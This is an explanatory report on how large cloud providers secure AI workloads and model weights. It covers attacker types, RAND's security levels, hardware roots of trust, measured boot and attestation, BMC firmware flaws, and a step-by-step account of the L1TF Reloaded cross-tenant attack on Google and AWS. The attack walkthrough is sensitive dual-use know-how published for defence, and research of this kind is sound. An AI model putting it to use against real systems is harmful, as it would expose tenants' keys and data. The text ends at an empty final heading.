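# How large cloud providers secure AI workloads: hardware roots of trust, privilege separation and isolated clusters

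## What does a cloud provider have to protect, and from whom?

A cloud provider rents out computing on servers in its data centres. Hyperscalers are the few providers that design and run their own very large fleets, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their customers, known as tenants, mostly share servers unless they specifically order dedicated ones. Google Cloud's *Google Infrastructure Security Design Overview* (2024) describes how Google spreads its own data and that of consumers and businesses across tens of thousands of near-identical machines.

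AI companies train and serve most large models on machines of this kind, and the most valuable thing they could lose is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding data and research. Someone who copies the weights pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. The defender's one natural advantage is that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, so a copy takes time to move and is easier to notice than a stolen password.

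*Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops but will increasingly confine them to data centres. As that happens, whoever runs the data centre takes on more of the responsibility for protecting them.

### One job, from request to chip

Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to let the public use it. It asks its cloud provider for a virtual machine with several accelerators attached. A virtual machine is a partition of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer, and that server is called the host. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU, Google's TPU or AWS's Trainium.

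The request reaches the provider's front end over the internet. On Google Cloud, a central identity service checks who sent it. Other services check whether that identity has permission for the action, whether the customer is within its quota and whether billing is in order, and they record the request in an audit log. The services behind the front end act only if every check passes. The credential used to make the request can be a password, a login token or an access key, which is a string that programs present in place of a password. Credentials are what an attacker would want to steal at this point, because a thief who presents a valid one passes the checks as the customer.

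Next the request reaches the control plane, the provider's management services. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines it as the set of administrative interfaces that create, change, list and delete resources. The data plane does the actual work, such as running the machine or reading from a disk. To launch one virtual machine, AWS's control plane has to find a host with spare capacity, allocate network interfaces, prepare a storage volume, generate credentials for the new machine and add its firewall rules. AWS says it keeps data planes simpler than control planes for reliability, but simpler software also tends to have fewer security flaws. An intruder who controls the control plane can create a login or open a firewall by issuing a command, without breaking into anything further down.

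The order then goes to a host. Besides processors and memory, a server board carries firmware, the low-level software stored in its chips that starts the machine before any operating system loads. Many boards also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff manage the server remotely, even when the server is off. An attacker has more to gain from altering either one than from stealing the data it holds, because altered firmware runs beneath all the software that loads later and can survive a complete reinstallation of that software.

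The hypervisor is the software on the host that divides one server into separate virtual machines and controls what each can reach. AWS builds its hosts on its Nitro platform, which, according to AWS (2024), underlies every type of virtual machine it has launched since the beginning of 2018. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how a separate card in the server, the only gateway between that server and the control plane, passes start and stop commands to the hypervisor, which then partitions the processors and memory and assigns the accelerators. Anyone who takes over a hypervisor can read the memory of every tenant on that host, unless special hardware protection prevents it.

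Once the virtual machine is running, the company's software loads the weights from storage. Google encrypts all user data before writing it to a physical disk, by default with keys that Google holds. AWS states that the keys for its storage volumes exist in readable form only in the protected memory of the Nitro cards, where neither its own operators nor customers' code can access them. A stolen disk is therefore of little use without the key. Training data is kept in the same storage, and an attacker may prefer to alter it rather than steal it, because a model trained on altered data can learn behaviour that the attacker chose.

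Ordinary encryption does not protect data while an accelerator is computing with it, because the accelerator needs the model's weights unencrypted in its own memory. That memory also holds users' prompts, which often include confidential documents, and the model's answers. Anyone who can read the memory can copy both the model and the conversations, and write access lets an attacker change what the model tells its users.

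### Who is responsible for which part

Providers accept responsibility for only part of this. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's duty, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. AWS secures everything from the host's operating system and the virtualisation layer down to the physical security of its buildings. The customer patches the operating system inside its virtual machine, configures the firewall that AWS supplies and decides what each account may do.

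The division of security responsibilities between provider and customer depends on the type of service. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a company that rents bare virtual machines is responsible for the operating system and everything that runs on it, while one that calls a model hosted by Microsoft leaves the operating system and the model's hosting environment to Microsoft. In every case, the customer is responsible for its data, its accounts and permissions, the devices its staff log in from, and its settings. For AI services, Microsoft also expects the customer to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

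A breach at the European Commission in March 2026 began on the customer's side. Attackers took about 340 GB of data from the AWS infrastructure behind the Commission's public websites. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) summarises the reconstruction by CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions. The Commission was using a version of Trivy, a software vulnerability scanner, that attackers had tampered with, and CERT-EU believes they got in through it. On 19 March the attackers obtained an AWS access key with management rights. They searched for more secrets, tested the credentials against AWS's token service, attached a new access key to an existing user and began exploring the environment. The Commission's security staff detected them on 24 March, and four days later the extortion group ShinyHunters published the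 data. According to Bug.hr's Croatian report *CERT-EU potvrdio da su podaci 29 institucija EU završili na dark webu*, 42 internal Commission clients and at least 29 other EU bodies used the affected hosting service.

Nothing in that sequence required a flaw in AWS, so securing the hardware and hypervisor perfectly would not have prevented the theft. The Tech Portal's *European Commission hit by data breach in AWS cloud system, launches investigation* (2026) likewise reported that suspicion fell on compromised credentials or weak access controls. The two-column picture doesn't fully cover this case, because the tampered tool came from neither the provider nor the customer and counts as the customer's problem only because the customer chose to run it.

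Other breaches happen on the provider's side. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. More than a decade earlier, in a phishing campaign called Operation Aurora, intruders took trade secrets from Google and other leading US companies. RAND lists Microsoft and Google among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. No tenant could have prevented either intrusion. Stealing source code is very different from stealing a model, but it lets an attacker search at leisure for flaws in software that tenants may depend on.

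### Five attackers

The people who might attempt such things differ mainly in where they start.

A malicious co-tenant already runs code on the same server as its target. Anyone with a payment card can rent a virtual machine, and the provider may place it on a server that also hosts a valuable target. The attacker can then try to break through the hypervisor, or infer the target's secrets from traces in shared hardware, such as how long an operation takes (a side-channel attack).

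An outsider with stolen credentials can get in the same way a legitimate user does, and working credentials are plentiful. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found more than 9,000 active AWS key pairs exposed in public. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the credentials tested still worked and that 768 keys gave full control of an account. Of those 768, 526 were root keys, which belong to the unrestricted login that comes with each account. This attacker needs very little skill. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts rated ways of stealing AI research know-how and judged that even the least capable adversaries could exploit exposed credentials.

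A rogue or coerced employee of the provider already has access to the control plane, or to systems close to it, because the job requires it. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and getting the attacker's own candidate hired. Its interviewees disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An AI company's own staff are also insiders, but the provider can do much less about them because the AI company, as the customer, grants their permissions.

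An attacker with physical or supply-chain access starts at the hardware. The attacker might be a technician on the data-centre floor, or someone at a factory or warehouse who alters a component before the provider installs it. Even cheap tools can be powerful. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. But the experts in the Brass-Gershovich study rated tampering with hardware during manufacture as substantially harder for low-capability attackers, who lack the factory relationships or sustained presence it requires.

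The last attacker is a state, which can do all of these at once, for example by planting an employee and intercepting a shipment while its hackers attack the login system. RAND identified 38 methods of stealing weights and judged eight of them probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Some states also have leverage over the provider itself. RAND warns that companies will find weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Published incidents are a poor guide to state attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

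### RAND's yardstick

These five describe an attacker's position but not its capability. A co-tenant may be a student or an intelligence agency, and a defence that stops the student may be useless against the agency. RAND's 2024 study defines five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), which measure what an attacker can bring to a single operation, and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

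| Level | Attacker's capacity (OC) | System's security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with limited security expertise spends several days and up to $1,000. | The system can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| 2 | One capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000. | The system can likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals. |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider abuses existing access. | The system can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. |
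| 4 | A hundred specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with state backing. | The system can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. |
| 5 | A thousand specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion. | One could plausibly claim that the system stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

RAND deliberately weakened its wording as the levels rise, from "likely" to "plausibly". It estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

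For each security level, RAND also listed the measures it considered the minimum, which it called a benchmark. The SL1 benchmark already includes keeping weights in a cloud provider's data centre. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for it. Later work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps RAND's scale, reprints both sets of definitions and extends them from weights to research know-how.

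The SL scale is based on interviews with 32 experts and a rough averaging of their opinions, not on tests of real systems against attackers of known strength. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim that a cluster meets SL2 is therefore fairly reliable, but a claim about SL4 is much closer to informed opinion.

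A level also describes a whole system, so strong protection in one place does not make up for a gap in another. If a company keeps its weights in a well-guarded cluster but a researcher has a less secure copy on a laptop, a thief will target the laptop.

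## How does a server prove what it is running?

Wiping a compromised server's disks and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malicious firmware. Security software can't reliably detect it either, because it gets its information about the hardware through lower layers, which include the firmware.

An implant called iLOBleed, which came to light in 2021, infected HPE servers at this level and destroyed data on their disks. *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that it returned even after administrators reinstalled the system. HPE had fixed the underlying flaw four years earlier, but the administrators had never installed the update.

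BMCs are a particularly good place to hide malicious code. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) explains that BMC firmware runs outside the host operating system's control and has full access to the system's resources. In June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium, which disclosed the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that it lets a remote attacker skip the login and was the first BMC flaw on the list.

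Many BMCs are also badly exposed. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) describes a scan by the Israeli company Lava that found 36,872 BMC interfaces on the public internet. About two thirds gave out a scrambled form of a password before login, which attackers can test guesses against for as long as they like. Some of the servers belonged to GPU providers and still had their factory passwords. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that the security researcher HD Moore has confirmed 123 BMC vulnerabilities across eight vendors, several of which let an attacker without credentials run code on the host.

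These figures describe the whole server market. Hyperscalers design many of their own boards and can close some of these routes. Google, for instance, says that the BMC on a running machine accepts only TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and ALTS, Google's internal equivalent. But a provider still needs a way to detect altered firmware on any one of its many thousands of servers.

### A boot, step by step

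*Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes how most modern computers start. The baseboard management controller (BMC) sets up the hardware and releases the main processor from reset, the state in which it runs no instructions. The processor loads the boot firmware from a flash chip, the firmware loads a small program called the boot loader from disk, and the boot loader loads the operating system. Anyone who controls one of these stages can control everything that runs after it.

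A hardware root of trust is a chip that starts before all of them. Google's version is Titan, a small low-power processor on the server board. Google's *Titan hardware chip* gives the sequence:

1. When the power comes on, Titan holds the main processor in reset and runs its own boot ROM, code that the factory fixed in the silicon and nobody can rewrite.
2. Titan tests its memory for tampering. The ROM checks the signature on Titan's own firmware and loads it.
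3. That firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware. Titan sits on the wiring between the processor and the flash chip, so it can read every byte first and block the processor's access until the check succeeds.
4. Titan releases the processor, which starts with the firmware that Titan has just checked.
5. Each later stage measures the next one before handing over control.
6. If all the measurements match a policy set in advance, Titan makes the machine's credentials available to the operating system.

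A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the key holder and hasn't changed since. A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code.

Providers use both verified boot and measured boot. Verified boot checks the code's signature and stops the machine if the check fails. This keeps out code that the owner never signed, but on its own it accepts an old version with a known vulnerability, because the old signature is still valid. Measured boot records a hash of the code and lets the machine continue. It stops nothing by itself, but the old version leaves a different hash from the new one, and other systems can act on the difference.

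### The hash chain

Measured boot combines all the measurements into one value, which the chip keeps in a protected register. Software can't set the register directly. It can only extend it by this rule:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose H(n) is the remainder of n divided by 97, written with two digits. The register starts at 00. The firmware is the number 1234, the boot loader is 5678 and the operating system kernel is 9040. An attacker then changes the boot loader to 5679.

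| Component | Expected boot | Boot with the altered loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | H(1234) = 70, then H(0070) = **70** | H(1234) = 70, then H(0070) = **70** |
| Boot loader | H(5678) = 52, then H(7052) = **68** | H(5679) = 53, then H(7053) = **69** |
| Kernel | H(9040) = 19, then H(6819) = **29** | H(9040) = 19, then H(6919) = **32** |

The kernel is identical in both columns, but the final values differ because each step includes the result of the one before. If the owner seals a credential to the value 29, the chip decrypts it only when the register holds 29. The altered machine ends at 32, so the credential stays locked. The malicious boot loader can't undo this, because the firmware measured it before it ran, and after that it can only extend the register further.

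An attacker could easily defeat this toy hash, since a boot loader of 5775 also gives 52. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second program with the same hash as a given one.

### What a locked credential does to an intruder

On its network, Google seals each machine's credential, a private key with a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check one another's certificates before they exchange traffic. When Google updates a server, its credential service requests an encryption key from Titan that works only if the machine boots the intended versions. The service checks that the key's policy matches the planned update, then issues a new credential, encrypts it with that key and stores it on the server's disk.

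A machine that boots anything its policy doesn't allow can't decrypt its credential, so it can't join its cluster or receive jobs until automated systems repair it. Google calls this implicit attestation, meaning that a machine that can use its credential must have met the policy. An attacker who plants altered firmware on such a server therefore gets a machine that can't work with the rest of the fleet, which is far less useful than hidden access to a working one.

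The same mechanism forces machines to take security updates. If researchers find a vulnerability in kernel version A, Google issues new credentials that only version B can unlock and revokes the old ones. Google handles vulnerabilities in Titan's own firmware through version numbers in the hardware. Firmware version X can obtain keys for version X and earlier versions, but not for X+1. Once Google seals the credentials to X+1, a Titan chip still running the vulnerable version can't unseal them.

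### Where each provider puts the check

Titan is one part of what Google calls its Titanium architecture, which also includes custom boards without debugging ports and separate processors that encrypt data on its way to disks and the network. Google also uses Caliptra, a root of trust built into a larger chip such as a CPU, GPU or TPU, because an attacker with access to the board can tamper with the relatively slow wiring between a separate chip like Titan and the processor. A root of trust inside the processor is much harder to reach. Google says its principle is to distrust every connector, cable and circuit-board trace between chips.

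AWS puts its root of trust on a separate card, the Nitro Controller, which boots and checks itself first. Firmware for the rest of the server is stored on an encrypted drive attached to that card. If the controller's startup checks find a change, the data needed to continue booting stays encrypted and AWS removes the machine from service.

The Nitro Security Chip extends this control to the main board, where customers' workloads run. It holds the main processors and any BMC in reset until the controller has verified their firmware. Afterwards it intercepts attempts to write to the board's firmware storage, and it can block traffic between the BMC and the processors. This matters most when AWS rents out a bare-metal server, because the customer then controls the processors without a hypervisor. Without the chip, a customer could leave an implant in the firmware that would still be there when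 the next customer used the server. Google also lists this attack as a threat.

Microsoft divides the work among more components. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) describes a datacenter secure control module, which combines the baseboard management controller (BMC) with the server's root of trust. Cloudflare explains that such a module moves the BMC and related components off the motherboard onto a small, separate board.

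Russinovich's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* introduced the Hydra BMC, which Microsoft designed with the chip maker Nuvoton. A BMC normally has privileged connections to the processor for collecting diagnostic data, and an attacker who takes over the BMC can use those connections too. Hydra contains its own root of trust, which can grant temporary access to a debugging connection only after the BMC has attested its state. Azure was already using an earlier design, Cerberus, to check BMC firmware and keep malware from persisting in it.

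Microsoft also helped create Caliptra, with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. Version 2.0 adds a circuit called Adams Bridge for cryptography meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The Azure Integrated HSM instead protects cryptographic keys. A hardware security module (HSM) stores keys and performs operations with them internally, so software can request a signature without seeing the key. Cloud HSMs usually sit elsewhere on the network. Russinovich (2024), in *Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation*, explains that customers must either wait for every operation to cross the network or copy the key into their own machine, where it loses protection. Microsoft's chip puts the module inside the server. An attacker who reads that server's memory won't find the keys, but one who controls a customer's virtual machine could still ask the module to use them.

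### Which parts outsiders can inspect, and which machines have them

Caliptra is the most open of these designs, with both its circuit descriptions and its firmware published. Google contributes to OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, and lists it among the projects used in its Titan chips, but that doesn't mean everything in a production Titan chip is public.

In spring 2026 Microsoft published the Integrated HSM's firmware and an independent audit under the SAFE programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open hardware designs. The report Microsoft links to covers one firmware version, 3.4.6.7. Microsoft had not yet released the driver and the rest of the software, but planned to. *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, from Microsoft, states that the code builds on Cerberus and includes the security processor's secure boot and attestation functions. According to *The HSM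 Battle for the Cloud*, by the consultancy ABI Research, the module is now certified at Level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, up from Level 2 in October 2025. Microsoft says Level 3 requires strong tamper resistance and protection against key extraction.

For Nitro, outsiders depend more on AWS's own account. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design in late 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific claims about Nitro's programming interfaces. AWS (2026) later presented it as affirming all of Nitro's security claims, a broader scope than Redford describes. An architecture review can find a bad design, but it doesn't involve trying to break into a production server.

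Open code helps only if somebody finds and fixes its mistakes. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws that let attackers bypass authentication or gain extra privileges in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC project. Customers also can't tell from published source code whether a particular server is running it.

Coverage is uneven too. Microsoft said that it would install the Integrated HSM in every new server from 2025, which leaves out the machines already in its data centres. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview* limits customers' direct use of the module to four series of AMD-based virtual machines, none of which is a GPU series. The virtual machines must run Windows on at least eight virtual cores, and customers have to opt in. The overview also excludes confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts, although Russinovich's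 2024 announcement had promised support for them.

Google says its boot controls apply to production machines "equipped with Titan". Some of its machines, such as the X4 type, use another manufacturer's server design. For these, Google passes management traffic through its own offload processor to avoid relying on that manufacturer's login system. AWS machine types from before 2018 may not run on Nitro, so customers using them would need to check. AWS's description of the Nitro Controller's secure boot covers only the most recent hardware.

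### Proving it to someone else

Sealed credentials work inside a provider's own network. Somebody outside it needs evidence they can check themselves, and remote attestation provides that through a short exchange:

1. The person or program doing the checking, known as the verifier, sends the server a new random number.
2. The root of trust signs a message containing that number and its current measurements, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
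3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key back to its manufacturer, which confirms that a genuine chip produced the answer.
4. The verifier checks that the answer contains the random number it just sent. Otherwise an attacker could replay an answer recorded before the machine was infected.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of the software it is willing to accept. In the earlier example it expects 29, so an answer of 32 fails.

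Malware in the operating system can relay or block these messages, but it can't produce a valid signature over false measurements. Customers can use this exchange to release a decryption key only to a machine that passes the check.

A correct answer shows which code the machine loaded, but that code can still have vulnerabilities. The outdated HPE firmware that iLOBleed exploited was genuine, so it would have passed any check that still accepted that version. A boot measurement also stays the same if an attacker later uses a bug to break into the running kernel. Finding such bugs takes other methods. For example, AWS says it has proved mathematically that the Nitro Controller's code for reading control messages has no memory-safety errors, a common kind of flaw that lets attackers run their own code.

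Attestation also depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. When Google gives Titan chips their identities, automated equipment handles the chips in a secure room with no people inside. Each chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses without exposing it, even to the device that programs the chip. Google records the matching public key in a registry and checks new servers against it. Customers can't inspect any of this. Someone who made a counterfeit chip that the registry accepted, or extracted a real chip's attestation key, could sign any measurements they chose.

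Many servers use a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores measurements and secrets. Russinovich warns that an attacker with physical access can tap the connection between a separate TPM and the processor to falsify measurements or read secrets. Project Kirkland, which Microsoft announced with Google, Intel and the chip maker Infineon, uses firmware updates alone to protect that connection with cryptography. It does not protect against a chip that was already malicious when it was delivered.

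### When the signature check is wrong

Firmware checks can themselves be flawed, as happened with BMCs from the server maker Supermicro. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), a report from the firmware security company Binarly, examines what these controllers do when an administrator uploads new firmware. The controller hashes the signed parts of the file and checks the result against the manufacturer's signature. But it took the list of parts to hash from the uploaded file itself. An attacker could edit the list so that the check covered an intact copy of the original code while the controller installed an altered version.

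Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025, and Binarly found a way around it. Binarly then found a similar flaw on a board that Supermicro advertised as having a BMC root of trust. Each time the controller started, that root of trust checked only the boot loader, not the altered kernel that loaded next. The board also accepted older firmware versions. Supermicro patched the second flaw too, and in January 2026 Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* described a way around that patch.

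An attacker would first need administrator access to the BMC, or would have to trick an administrator into installing the file. Those are real obstacles for an outsider, but much less so for a rogue technician or a previous customer of a badly run bare-metal service. *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), MITRE's public record of the flaw on the advertised board, includes a CISA assessment that lists no known exploitation.

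The hyperscalers' designs address several of these weaknesses. Titan and the Nitro Controller check BMC firmware from outside the BMC, so an attacker who controls the BMC doesn't also control the check. Google's measurements continue past the boot loader, and its version-bound credentials shut out older releases. An attack like the one on Supermicro's boards should therefore leave a machine without a working credential, unless the provider's own code for reading firmware files contains a similar mistake. Binarly could test Supermicro's code because anyone can buy the board or download its firmware. Outside researchers have no comparable access to most of the hyperscalers' hardware, so the evidence for its security comes mainly from the providers' design documents and the few audits they have published.

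## What keeps one customer's virtual machine out of another's?

Secure boot can establish that a host loaded the right hypervisor. The hypervisor then has to keep the tenants' virtual machines apart while they run, even though each tenant has administrator access to its own and can run any code in it.

### Two layers of address translation

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into memory locations using page tables kept by the operating system. Inside a virtual machine, this gives only a location in the memory the virtual machine appears to have. The processor looks that up in a second set of tables, which only the hypervisor can change, to find the location in the server's actual memory. This is called second-stage translation, and Intel's name for the second set is extended page tables.

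Suppose a program in tenant A's virtual machine reads its page 5. A's operating system translates page 5 into page 12, and the hypervisor's table for A translates page 12 into page 8,300 of the server's memory. Tenant B also has a page 12, but the hypervisor's table for B translates it into page 41,000. A can't reach page 41,000 by changing its own tables, because no entry in the hypervisor's table for A points to that page.

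Devices need a different arrangement, because several tenants may share one disk or network card. Hypervisors traditionally give each virtual machine an imitation device. When the guest (the software inside the virtual machine) writes to its disk, the hypervisor intercepts the request, checks it and carries it out on the real disk. A guest can also send the hypervisor a direct request, called a hypercall. All the code that handles these requests reads input from a customer who may be hostile, and a bug in that code could let the customer take over the host.

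Tenants on one host also share its processors. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a standard virtual machine gets whole processor cores and its own block of memory for as long as it runs. Two tenants never use a core at the same time, so they don't share its innermost caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. AWS names one exception, the A1 type, where tenants share the second-level cache. On the cheaper "burstable" types, tenants can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears what the previous one left behind. Smaller virtual machines may still share the outermost cache. On a typical Intel server with two processors, a virtual machine half the largest size fills one processor and shares none of its caches.

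### Moving code off the host

In a conventional design, the code that emulates disks and network cards runs on the same processors as customers' virtual machines. AWS moved this code to its Nitro cards, which handle storage, networking and management. The hypervisor left on the main processors does little more than allocate memory and processor time. Google's Titanium and Microsoft's Azure Boost also move storage and network processing to separate hardware.

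A guest therefore has much less code to attack on the host. If it exploits a bug in the networking software, it gains access to a card, not to the software that controls other tenants' memory. AWS adds that this processing no longer passes customers' data through the host's memory and caches, so the data leaves fewer traces there. The cards still take requests from customers and hold encryption keys, so a flaw in a card's software could also be serious.

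### An old Intel flaw and its partial fix

Until 2025 nobody had publicly reported a realistic transient execution attack against a commercial cloud, and many specialists doubted that one would work. *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) showed that one does. The attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two flaws that researchers had known about since January 2018.

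Modern processors guess which instructions will come next, run them early and discard the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work is called transient execution. Discarding it restores the registers and memory but not the caches, and a program can tell what is in a cache by timing its own reads, since cached data arrives faster. To extract a secret byte, an attacker makes the transient instructions read a 256-slot array at the position given by that byte. The attacker then times a read of every slot, and the position of the fastest one is the byte's value.

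L1 Terminal Fault, or L1TF, is a flaw in older Intel processors, including server chips up to the Skylake generation. A processor should stop when it meets a page-table entry marked invalid. Before the affected processors stop, they treat the address in the entry as a real memory location, skipping the hypervisor's table, and check whether the core's innermost cache, called L1, holds data from there. In the example above, tenant A can write 41,000 into an entry in its own tables, mark it invalid and try to read memory through it. If B's data is in the L1 cache of A's core at that moment, A's transient instructions get it.

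Only new processors or turning off second-stage translation fully stops this, and the second option is very slow. Providers instead try to keep other people's secrets out of the cache. The hypervisor sometimes empties the L1 cache before it returns a core to a guest, and it never runs two tenants on one core at the same time. AWS (2018) announced new protections on all its EC2 hosts on the day Intel published the flaw.

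These measures leave a gap because an Intel core usually runs two threads at once, and both use the same L1 cache. While one of A's threads runs A's code, the other may have entered the hypervisor, and A can read whatever the hypervisor loads into the cache during that time. A hypervisor can close the gap by idling one thread whenever the other enters the hypervisor, but this greatly reduces performance, and neither AWS nor Google did it. Linux's documentation called the practical risk "debatable". The hypervisor rarely loads anything secret in normal operation, so an attacker would mostly see uninteresting data.

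### Half of a Spectre attack

The second flaw gives the attacker a way to choose what the hypervisor loads. It is a weaker form of Spectre, which exploits code like this:

1. If the index is smaller than the size of array A, continue.
2. Read the value x at that index of A.
3. Read array B at a position that depends on x.

An attacker who controls the index supplies valid values many times, until the processor predicts that the check will pass. When the attacker then supplies a huge index, the processor mispredicts, transiently reads a secret far outside A in step 2, and in step 3 leaves a trace in the cache that reveals the secret. Code of this kind is called a Spectre gadget, and programmers have worked hard to find and remove it.

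A half-Spectre gadget has only the first two steps. It brings a secret into the cache, but no later step reveals its value, so people considered it harmless. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the attack, says such gadgets are still very common for that reason. Any array access with a bounds check can be one.

L1TF lets an attacker read the L1 cache but not choose what the hypervisor loads into it. The attacker can control what is loaded with a half-Spectre gadget, which provides no way to read the data. By using one on each of the core's two threads, the attacker can read any memory mapped in the hypervisor's page tables.

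Researchers found half-Spectre gadgets in the Xen hypervisor in 2019 and described how an attacker might combine them with L1TF. A demonstration from the same year used a gadget planted on purpose. Hertogh and colleagues credit both, and carried out the first complete attack of this kind on unmodified hypervisors. They found the gadget for it in a few hours of reading the code of KVM, the open-source Linux hypervisor on which both AWS and Google build theirs. The gadget is in the code that handles a hypercall a guest can make to give up processor time to another of its virtual processors. The guest supplies that processor's number, which KVM uses as the array index. Google had tried to clear KVM of half-Spectre gadgets in 2020 but missed this one.

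### The attack on two production clouds

With the providers' permission, the researchers rented whole servers from Google (type N1) and AWS (type C5) through the ordinary customer interface. Neither company told them which hypervisor version or defences it used. On each server, they started a small attacking virtual machine and several victim virtual machines running the Nginx web server with default settings. They tried to steal the web server's private TLS key, which would let a thief impersonate the website.

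The attack proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The attacker checks that the processor is old enough. The hypervisor can misreport the model, so the program measures how many recent branches (points where code can go one of two ways) the processor remembers: 93 on Skylake and earlier, 194 on newer chips such as Ice Lake. One newer generation without the flaw also gives 93, so this is only a first filter. Timing tests then show which defences are on.
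2. The attacker triggers the gadget over and over on one thread while the other scans physical memory for the gadget's array. Standard Linux maps all of the server's memory as one continuous block, so once the attacker knows where the array is, simple arithmetic gives the index for any other location.
3. Starting from the hypervisor's records about the attacker's own virtual machine, the program follows pointers from one record to the next until it reaches the list of everything running on the host. There it finds the other virtual machines.
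4. It reads the victim's page tables and the hypervisor's tables for that victim. It can now translate any of the victim's addresses.
5. It goes through the victim's list of running programs, finds Nginx and reads the two prime numbers from which it can rebuild the key.

The program read about one byte per second. It got about 95% of bytes right on AWS but only about half on Google, which had an extra defence that it hasn't described publicly. A single misread pointer would make every later step wrong, so the program checks its results as it goes. For example, when it moves to the next item in a two-way list, it confirms that the new item points back to the old one. It can also check the key easily, because a misread number would almost certainly not be prime.

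On Google's mostly idle servers, 25 of 28 runs recovered the complete key, in 14.2 hours on average. The other three failed because the attack never found the array. The search for the array took about three quarters of the average time and varied by chance from half an hour to three days. The researchers then added three large virtual machines that kept the caches, disks and network busy, and had an outside server request pages from the victim 100 times a second. All ten runs under this load succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. The attacks went on for months, and neither company's monitoring detected them.

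An AI company has little reason to fear losing its weights directly this way, because leaking a terabyte at one byte per second would take nearly 32,000 years. But a 2,048-bit key is only 256 bytes, and a password or cloud access key is shorter. A thief who reads a credential for the company's storage can then download the weights through the normal interface at full speed.

### Why AWS's customers were safer

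The same gadget was present on AWS, and the program read the hypervisor's memory there about as well as on the researchers' own test server. It also detected the two victim machines, but it couldn't read their contents because AWS leaves guests' memory out of the hypervisor's own page tables. A transient read also has to go through those tables, so the gadget couldn't bring the victims' data into the cache.

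AWS claims that this design gave Nitro "natural immunity" to L1TF. The experiment supports the claim for most guest memory. However, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) report in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that they could still read one of the hypervisor's records about a victim machine, which was missing from the main memory map but mapped in another region. They didn't establish whether guests' data might also appear elsewhere, such as in buffers for disk and network traffic. AWS didn't give them a full list of what it unmaps, and they urged the company to publish one because Nitro's security depends on those details.

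Saidi wrote in AWS's public response, *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, that guest data on Nitro "is not at risk". The researchers agreed that there was no direct risk to customers but still thought the leak weakened the system. Operating systems place their code at random addresses to make other bugs harder to exploit, and someone who can read the hypervisor's memory can find those addresses.

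### The fixes, and the limits of the test

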